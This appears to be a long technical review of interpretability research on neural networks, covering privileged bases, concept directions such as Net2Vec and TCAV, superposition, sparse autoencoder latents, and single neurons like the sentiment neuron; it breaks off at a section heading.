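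Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of magnitude about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all of them. If a concept's direction lay exactly halfway between the axes of two units, each unit would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, while a random direction would typically have one of only about 0.06. Both units would match the concept much better than random directions do, although neither would be the right direction. The rotation tests are good evidence that interpretable directions lie closer to the units' axes than expected by chance, but not that they lie on those axes.

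### Why the axes can matter

The rotation in *Network Dissection* does not change what the network can compute. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, g the rest of the network, and Q the rotation. The rotated layer produces r = Qf(x), and g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the original answers because Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so its weights can include Qᵀ.

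A network can learn to use rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained the upper ones from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

If nothing distinguishes one set of axes from another, it is odd that training should favour any. The explanation lies in what happens before the activations leave the layer. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, which computes W₂W₁x. For any rotation O,

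W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x.

Replacing the weights W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ leaves every output the same. Nothing in training favors one version over the other, so a single unit in such a network could represent anything.

A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose the network rotates the cat and car signals before applying the ReLU. A strong car with a faint cat, (0.5, 1), gives P = −0.35 and R = 1.06. A stronger car with no cat, (0, 1.5), gives P = −1.06 and R = 1.06. The ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so both pictures become (0, 1.06), and no later layer can recover which one contained a cat. The ReLU would have left both pairs of values unchanged on the original axes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis.

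Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters in a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated the first layer's sums before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same with the second layer and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they replaced the layers with untrained ones, and it rose more in later layers. The 51.7 per cent in the AlexNet experiment is consistent with this result because the rotation there came after the ReLU, so the next layer could reverse it.

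Features need not line up with the axes of a privileged basis, even though those axes have a role in the computation. The longer *Network Dissection* paper reports that adding batch normalisation to a scene-trained AlexNet significantly reduced the number of interpretable units but barely changed accuracy, which was 50.5 per cent with it and 50.0 per cent without. The paper attributes the reduction to batch normalisation making it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. The ReLU still acts on each unit, so the network still has a privileged basis, but fewer concepts line up with its axes.

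Some layers lack this kind of privileged basis. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the layers add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one, so there is no obvious reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. But Brown and colleagues cite evidence that some unusually large features lie along single coordinates.

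### Learning a direction for each concept

To find out how close a concept lies to a single unit, researchers have to compare the best unit with the best direction rather than a random one. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made this comparison in *Net2Vec* with the same labelled pictures, mostly using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

For each concept, their method learns one weight per unit, and these weights define a direction in activation space. In the segmentation task, it marks the places where each unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent, adds up the weights of the units marked at each place, and predicts the concept wherever the sum is positive. In the classification task, it averages each unit's activation over the picture and uses a weighted sum of these averages to predict whether the concept appears anywhere.

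A weighted combination of units can always at least match its best unit on the pictures used to choose the weights, so Fong and Vedaldi scored the combination and the unit on other pictures. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
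| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi report gains by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and five to six in networks trained without them. These factors must refer to segmentation, because the classification test contained equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept, so guessing scores 50 per cent and no method can more than double that. The larger gains without labels suggest that those networks spread each concept over more units.

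Most of the failures seem to come from a lack of data. In the fifth layer, the combination did worse than the best unit at classifying 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. With so few examples, 256 weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training images.

When Fong and Vedaldi scored each picture of a dog or a train separately, the best single unit often missed the object entirely, with an IoU of zero, usually because its activation did not exceed its threshold anywhere in the picture. Scores pooled over all pictures do not show these misses, much as the Monarch unit's top 60 images left out most of the Monarchs.

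But the combinations drew unevenly on the layer's units. When the researchers kept only the units with the largest weights, segmentation was best with 16 of the 256 units for objects and 8 for materials and parts, while colours needed 128. Classification needed about 15 units for scenes and about 50 for most other kinds of concept. For 82 per cent of the concepts, the units that did better alone tended to get significantly larger weights in the combination.

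In the classification task, randomly rotating the averaged activations would not change how well the best direction can do, since the weights could rotate too. But it would probably increase the number of axes needed, because each new axis would mix nearly all the old ones. One unit is not enough for scenes, but 15 almost are, which suggests that the original axes are special. Later research still treats the number of units as an open choice. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, compares its own method with a single unit, a combination of 16 units and a combination of all units.

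Individual units also helped represent several concepts. One fifth-layer unit seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. Units are shared partly because there are 682 concepts with pixel labels and only 256 units. As with the Aniston neuron, a unit that looks shared may also be specific to a broader category, in this case the torsos of grazing animals.

Fong and Vedaldi found that the learned directions had some structure. The direction for "dog" was close to that for "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. When they added the "blue" direction to the "grass" direction and subtracted "green", the nearest concept to the resulting vector was "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17, so the two were still far apart.

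Klindt and colleagues describe earlier experiments that gave a similar result without starting from a list of concepts. They formed "virtual neurons", which are linear combinations of units, and found them more interpretable on average than the units themselves. This held in convolutional networks and in recordings of neural responses to pictures.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the researcher define a concept with example pictures. To find a direction for "striped", the researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

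They then test whether moving along v affects the network's answer. If h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, its sensitivity to stripes for a picture x is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The share of zebra pictures for which S is positive is the TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90 per cent of zebra pictures.

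A linear classifier finds a direction even if the chosen pictures have nothing in common. With thousands of units and only 30 pictures in each group, a boundary can separate practically any two groups perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which one layer seemed to use dots to recognise zebras.

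A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.009. An average score of 0.53 would then pass, although the concept raises the zebra score for barely more than half of the pictures.

### Directions that the network may not use

Net2Vec shows only that a concept can be read from a layer. The network itself may never combine its units the way Net2Vec does, just as the brain may never combine face cells the way a neuroscientist's decoder does. The directional derivative partly answers this objection because it depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

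Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they had independent evidence of what each network relied on. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom. The captions were always right in one training set, and a varying share of them was random in the others. A network that relied on the captions should fail without them, so accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much each network relied on the image. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the TCAV score for the image rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy without captions.

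This is good evidence that the scores can show which of two very different cues a network relies on. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the exact direction the classifier found. Suppose two units are always active together for stripes, but the next layer takes input only from the first. Both units separate the examples equally well, so the classifier may give them equal weight. The derivative along that direction is positive, although the second unit has no effect. If the classifier used only the second unit, the derivative would be zero and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network ignores stripes.

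A direction learned from examples of a concept also reflects whatever else the examples share. Kim and colleagues found that the score for "apron" was sensitive to a direction for "female". If the pictures of women also differed in their backgrounds from the random pictures used for comparison, part of that sensitivity could come from the backgrounds.

Finally, a derivative describes only the effect of a very small step. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. A small step can therefore raise the zebra score even if a step ten times as long in the same direction lowers it. This problem affects both directions and single units.

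A more direct test of what the network uses would be to remove the concept's direction and compare the damage with that from removing the best unit, as Leavitt and Morcos proposed for curves. The rotated ablations in AlexNet and ResNet18 don't test this because they removed random directions.

### Axes shared by brains and networks

If a network's axes are arbitrary, the axes of two separately trained networks should be unrelated. The usual methods for comparing networks with each other or with brains, such as CCA, are unaffected by rotations, so they cannot show whether the axes are related. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) therefore introduces a measure that matches individual neurons across networks, so its result depends on what each neuron responds to.

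Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that the axes are consistent between individuals' brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas, and help the system generalise under biologically realistic constraints. The artificial networks have these axes without any information about how important faces or food are to people, so that importance cannot be the only reason for the axes.

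Brown and colleagues had found much less agreement. They matched the units of separately trained networks as well as possible and measured how strongly the matched units varied together. The match hardly improved as the networks widened, and it was worse than the match between two untrained networks at all but the narrowest widths. When two networks shared their first two blocks of layers, the later layers matched considerably better.

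The two findings are compatible if they concern different questions. Axes can agree more than arbitrary rotations of the same activations would, which is what Khosla and colleagues mean by privileged, and still be far from a unit-by-unit match. In that case, knowing what one network's units respond to gives a researcher some idea of what to expect in another, but the researcher still has to examine the second network's units.

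Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the choice of axes affects accuracy. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and penalizing others for matching them. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference were significantly more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

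Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that nonlinear functions make some axes better than others. But rewarding similarity to the reference network also guides a network toward a solution that has already been learned, and penalizing similarity drives it away from that solution. The similarity measure also covers the whole population of neurons, so the penalty can change more than the axes. Rotating the reference network's activations would separate these explanations. If matching the rotated activations helped as much as matching the original ones, the benefit would come from the information in the reference network and not from its axes.

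*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that a sufficiently hard task has so few good solutions that networks which perform it well must share axes, matching even at the level of single units. CIFAR-10 seems not to be that hard, since Brown and colleagues' networks learned it without converging on the same axes, and Leavitt and Morcos could change their networks' class selectivity a great deal with little loss of accuracy. But the theory is about minimal solutions, and these networks may have had many more units than they needed.

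## Superposition and sparse autoencoder latents

Concepts in image networks often have directions close to a unit's axis but not exactly on it. Language model researchers have proposed an explanation that began with two kinds of neuron.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One CLIP neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Like the Halle Berry neuron, it seemed to stand for an idea rather than anything visible. This made studying networks one neuron at a time look promising.

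A year earlier, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Unlike the unit for animal torsos, the InceptionV1 neuron cannot count as specific to a broader category, since no natural category includes cats and cars. According to Elhage and colleagues, such neurons led to the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

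### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether a network can do this at all. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space, and b contains one constant, or bias, per feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I_i:

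L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

How the model represented five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

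Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The calculation below assumes that every direction has length 1 and only the first feature is active.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wᵀh | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
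| With a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, interference gives the four absent features nonzero values, two positive and two negative. The ReLU removes the negative values, and the bias removes the positive ones. The bias also shrinks the active feature to 0.69, but longer directions can compensate. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output for the first feature is 1 again. A feature at half strength would then come out as only 0.28, which may be why the trained models used only a slight negative bias.

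This method fails when certain features are active together. For example, the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2. With the longer directions, the model would output 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present.

Sparse features rarely interfere with each other because they are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, compared with only 16 per cent if each is active half the time. Without the ReLU, negative interference would increase the loss as much as positive interference, and Elhage and colleagues show that the resulting linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

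Whether two features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Where possible, features that occurred together in the toy models had separate dimensions at right angles, and features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. Superposition therefore explains a neuron that responds to both cats and cars better than it explains the Aniston neuron, which also responded to a person associated with her.

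### Polysemantic neurons in the toy model

The compressed layer in this model has no ReLU of its own and therefore no privileged basis, so the pentagon could be rotated by any angle. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained another model, with 40 ReLU neurons, to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were frequently active, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became active less often, a few neurons came to represent several unimportant features each, and eventually every neuron was polysemantic.

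Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. AlexNet's Monarch unit looks similar, and superposition could explain its weaker responses to other classes. Superposition less easily explains why some pictures of Monarchs did not activate the unit at all, unless the unit's main feature is something that only some pictures of Monarchs contain.

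Real layers have far more than two dimensions, so any two features in superposition can interfere less with each other. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. But the interference from all active features adds up, which limits how many can be active at once.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, derive limits for the simpler task of recovering which features are on when each is either on or off. With d dimensions and n features, recovery works with high probability for about d/log n randomly chosen active features, given suitable feature directions. If recovery has to work for every combination of active features, their guarantee covers only about √d of them. Ignoring constant factors, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a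 million features could handle roughly 300 active features in the first case and 64 in the second.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. In an example from the same paper, red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same point, so no method of reading the layer can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, each point corresponds to only one set of values.

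*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and distinguishes three outcomes by the number of features the model represents. If this number is at most m, the directions can all be at right angles. If it is between m and n, directions overlap and the model still leaves out some features. If it equals n, the model represents every feature. The two, four and five features in the earlier example illustrate these outcomes, although those features differed in importance.

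These results show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

### Recovering directions with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, no rotation of its axes can align a separate axis with each feature. Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without superposition, but expected this to make them perform much worse. Their main alternative was to leave the network unchanged and search its activations for more directions than the layer has dimensions, with only a few active for any given input.

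A sparse autoencoder does this. It is a small network trained on the activations of another network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They recorded activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model. If a is such a vector, the autoencoder calculates

f_i(a) = ReLU(e_i · a + c_i)

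â = b + Σ_i f_i(a) d_i.

The first line, the encoder, gives the activity f_i of each latent, which depends on a learned direction e_i and a constant c_i. The second, the decoder, reconstructs the activation vector by adding up the latents' output directions d_i, each multiplied by its activity, and a constant vector b. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(a) ‖d_i‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each activity by the length of d_i prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

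The penalty favors latents that lie along feature directions. In the pentagon, the vector for feature 1 alone is (1, 0). A latent along that direction can reconstruct it with an activity of 1. The latents for features 2 and 5 together can also reconstruct it exactly, but each needs an activity of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. The encoder has the same form as the second half of the toy model, Wᵀh followed by a bias and a ReLU, but the autoencoder has to learn the directions from the activations alone.

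Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for any token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Dead latents, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million working latents.

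### Latents compared with neurons

The residual stream receives the output of neurons in all earlier layers, so the latents might just duplicate individual neurons. To check, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of latents from the smallest autoencoder and correlated each one's activity with that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it could account for at most 9 per cent of the variance in the latent's activity. The researchers also examined some of the best matches and found almost no similarity in meaning between the neurons and the latents.

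Neurons could still be just as easy to interpret, so the researchers compared random samples of each.

| Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 latents and 50 neurons | Researchers inspected the text that activated each one | Neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts |
| 100 latents and 100 neurons | Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text | Predictions were significantly better for latents on average |
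| Random latents and neurons from the previous layer | Claude 3 Opus rated from 0 to 3 how well the activating text matched the explanation | Latents were significantly more specific |

The three results agree, and random sampling prevents researchers from showing only the best examples. But a dictionary of a million latents can assign one to a very narrow topic, and narrow topics are easier to describe, so part of the latents' advantage may come from their number. The latents also leave up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, whereas the neurons' activations together determine everything their layer adds to the residual stream.

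The ratings also measure something close to precision, because the researchers started from text that activates a latent and judged whether it fits the explanation. They rated about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked latents. Strong activations nearly always fitted, and weak ones fitted less well. The hit rate was harder to measure. One latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but this is only a basic check.

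Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that for rare features, most of the images above a threshold lie just above it. So if a latent is interpreted only from these images, a small change in the threshold can replace many of them and make the latent appear to mean something else.

Changing latents and observing the output provides better evidence. One latent was active for programming errors, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues held it at three times its maximum activity while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message. When they gave it a large negative value while the model processed faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without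 the fault.

This is the test for control described at the start, and the latent passes it in both directions. However, the values used are far outside the normal range. Holding the bridge latent at ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but this doesn't show what the latent contributes when someone merely mentions the bridge.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

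Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can help represent every input even if the layer has no more features than dimensions. The graded code for coloured shapes, which represents two features with two units, is an example.

To demonstrate superposition in a real layer, researchers would have to count its features and find more of them than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argue indirectly that large language models contain information about people with very little public presence, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. This makes a strictly local code, with one neuron per person, implausible, but a model could also represent each person by combining features from a smaller set, such as nationality, profession and period.

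The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder does not show how many features a layer represents, because the researcher chooses it. Suppose a layer represents four colours and four shapes along eight directions, all of length 1 and at right angles. It has eight features in eight dimensions and no superposition. An autoencoder with one latent for each colour and each shape reconstructs a red square with two latents, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. An autoencoder with one latent for each of the sixteen combinations uses only the red-square latent, whose direction is halfway between "red" and "square" and whose activity is √2, or about 1.41. Leaving aside the constants, both reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower with the sixteen latents. A researcher who took these latents for the network's features would count sixteen features in eight dimensions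 and wrongly conclude that they were in superposition.

### Split, merged and dominant latents

The same example shows how a sparse autoencoder can merge features that the network represents separately and split a feature that the network represents once. "Red" no longer has its own latent and is instead split across four latents for red shapes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists duplicated, split and absorbed features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. In absorption, a latent for something general stays inactive when a more specific latent is active, so a latent for "red" might not activate for red squares. The survey also lists instability across seeds, which means that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different latents. This makes it harder to treat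 latents as the network's own parts.

Latents can also be polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, trained on several language models. They measured a latent's dominance, its share of the total latent activity for an input. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activity, and in some they accounted for over 30 per cent. If activity were spread evenly over 4,000 latents, ten of them would account for 0.25 per cent.

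Dominant latents tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant, meaning that several had almost the same output direction. An average that weights every latent equally hides this, just as overall accuracy hid the damage from removing the bed unit. A random sample can also miss the dominant latents. If ten latents out of 10,000 are dominant, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. The comparison of 100 latents with 100 neurons could therefore be accurate for typical latents but provide little information about those that account for much of the activity.

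A stronger sparsity penalty may not help. In autoencoders trained on the early language model GPT-2 Small, greater sparsity was associated with greater dominance in 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang suggest that the penalty may concentrate activity in a few latents instead of dividing it among more precise ones. However, dominance, like class selectivity, does not measure influence on the model's output.

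### Grandmother cells off the neuron axes

A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has much in common with a grandmother cell. It stands for one familiar thing, it responds to pictures and to descriptions in different languages, and a reader can interpret it on its own. It is also part of a very sparse code. Fewer than 300 of a million latents, or less than 0.03 per cent, are active for an average token, well below the 0.5 per cent or so that Waydo and colleagues estimated for neurons in the human medial temporal lobe.

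Similar doubts also apply to the bridge latent, which is weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, as the Aniston neuron was active for Lisa Kudrow. Bowers could answer that the latent still codes only for the bridge. Templeton and colleagues mention this kind of explanation, that weak activity reflects related ideas, but they also consider uncertainty in the model, flaws in the autoencoder and interference between directions that are not quite at right angles. If interference is the cause, the response to other landmarks is a side effect of how the layer stores features and has no meaning of its own.

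By Plaut and McClelland's reasoning, the same activity can be a distributed code with respect to the model's neurons and a local one with respect to the latents. Removing a latent means removing a direction to which many neurons may contribute, and removing any one of those neurons might barely affect that direction. Konorski's gnostic units were physical cells, whereas the encoder that calculates a latent is not part of the language model. Steering only partly answers whether the model uses a latent's direction as a unit.

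Ivanitskiy and colleagues begin their theory by presenting distributed representation as the more plausible alternative to grandmother cells. It is more plausible at the level of neurons, but the explanation of superposition is still based on an ideal of one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they describe real networks as noisy simulations of such larger networks. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to reconstruct the larger network, in which each unit could be explained on its own.

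### The stated reasons for turning to directions

Many researchers turned from neurons to directions shortly after the experiments on class selectivity came out between 2018 and 2020. The papers that introduced the new approach to language models give reasons for the change other than those experiments.

Elhage and colleagues start from directions that researchers had already found. In models that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", and image generators have similar directions. Interpretable neurons also support the view that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues add a theoretical reason for this view. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can read a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. They doubt that neurons are enough because some neurons are polysemantic and because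 a network could usefully represent so many things.

Elhage and colleagues cite the 2018 ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, and a critical study of a neuron that tracks sentiment in text, as examples of scepticism about interpretable neurons. They say researchers responded with extremely detailed studies of a few neurons, including curve detectors and the multimodal neurons of CLIP, to establish conclusively that some neurons detect an understandable property.

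Templeton and colleagues base their approach on two hypotheses, that networks represent concepts as directions and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If both are true, they write, the natural approach is dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. They do not give the low importance of class-selective units as a reason. Later accounts are similar. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces sparse autoencoders to work exploring the superposition hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of research on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues do not mention the selectivity experiments in their short history of the field.

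The method is older than those experiments. Klindt and colleagues list attempts since 1989 to extract interpretable codes from distributed representations, most of them using word vectors. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues replaced the axes of a standard word representation with a sparse code, and precision on a test of interpretability with human judges rose from 46 to 92 per cent. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to find the word that did not belong in a group, and accuracy rose from 57 per cent with the original axes to 71 per cent with sparse ones. Before the 2018 ablation study of class-selective units, researchers therefore already had evidence that other directions could be easier to interpret than the given axes.

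The selectivity experiments may have made some researchers more willing to give up on single neurons, even if they didn't give this as a reason. Elhage and colleagues clearly knew of the experiments. But the documents support only a modest role for them, as one source of doubt about single neurons. The case for directions rested on word vectors, polysemantic neurons and sparse coding.

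## Single neurons in language models, from the sentiment neuron to neuron circuits

Directions became the usual unit of explanation for language models, but interest in single neurons is older and has recently revived. The best-known neuron comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. It was recurrent, meaning that it read text in order and updated its 4,096 units after every byte.

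Radford and colleagues tested what the model had learned about sentiment by running labelled reviews through it, recording the units' final values and training a linear classifier on them. With little labelled data, the classifier did best when a penalty pushed most of its weights to zero, which suggested that few units mattered. They inspected the weights and found one unit that tracked sentiment almost by itself.

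On full-length IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

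They also generated reviews with the network while holding the unit at 1 or −1. At 1 it mostly produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1 every sample contained complaints, although some also contained friendly sentences. The unit therefore passes the test for control described at the start. Part of the effect may be indirect, because the network's output becomes part of its input. After it generates a sentence calling a product a waste of money, its other units also receive evidence that the review is negative.

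### Readable and steerable, but not needed

Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They trained classifiers on all the units of the published network, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each classifier got right.

| Reviews | All units | All but the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
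|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short film reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews. Weak signals can reach this accuracy when combined. If each of 100 units classifies only 56 per cent of reviews correctly, and the noise in the units is independent and normally distributed, their sum classifies about 93 per cent correctly. But a single unit that comes close to the accuracy of a hundred others combined is still unusual, even though Donnelly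 and Roegiest found a few more that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Radford and colleagues' results, the other units add little to the sentiment neuron, at least on IMDB, and in Donnelly and Roegiest's, the sentiment neuron adds little to the other units. Both are true if the sentiment neuron and the other units carry the same information, as with the duplicated cat unit.

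A unit can be readable and steerable without being needed. Suppose units A and B both equal 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the network writes praise whenever 2A + B is positive. The sentiment can be read from A alone. Holding A at 1 produces praise even when B is −1, because 2 − 1 = 1. But if A is held at zero, B still produces the right continuation every time.

Whether the sentiment neuron is like A remains uncertain, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs. The neuron was still active in the language model, so other units could have received their information about sentiment from it at earlier steps. Leavitt and Morcos describe the result as a minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, but this holds only for the network combined with a retrained classifier. Testing whether the language model itself relies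 on the neuron would require holding the neuron at a neutral value while the model reads and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next byte.

The label "sentiment" may also be too broad. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, and a classifier that used all the units' final values fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review was unaffected. The test covered all 4,096 units, not the sentiment unit alone, but it suggests that their final values reflect the last few words more than the whole review.

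### Neurons selective for linguistic features

In other language models, removing selective neurons did more harm. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) studied networks that translate text or predict the next word. They used two methods to find neurons. One trains a classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, and uses it to find the neurons most relevant to that property. The other needs no labels and uses correlations between models to find neurons important to the model itself. They then removed these neurons and measured the network's performance again. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

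Morcos and colleagues found the opposite for class-selective units on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the two studies looked at different kinds of features. Part of speech matters for almost every word a translation model produces, so losing information about it should lower the overall score, while a unit that responds only to one class of picture can affect only a small share of the answers. Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the network itself, so their result is more direct evidence of what a trained model relies on than the sentiment neuron test.

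### MLP activations and MLP outputs

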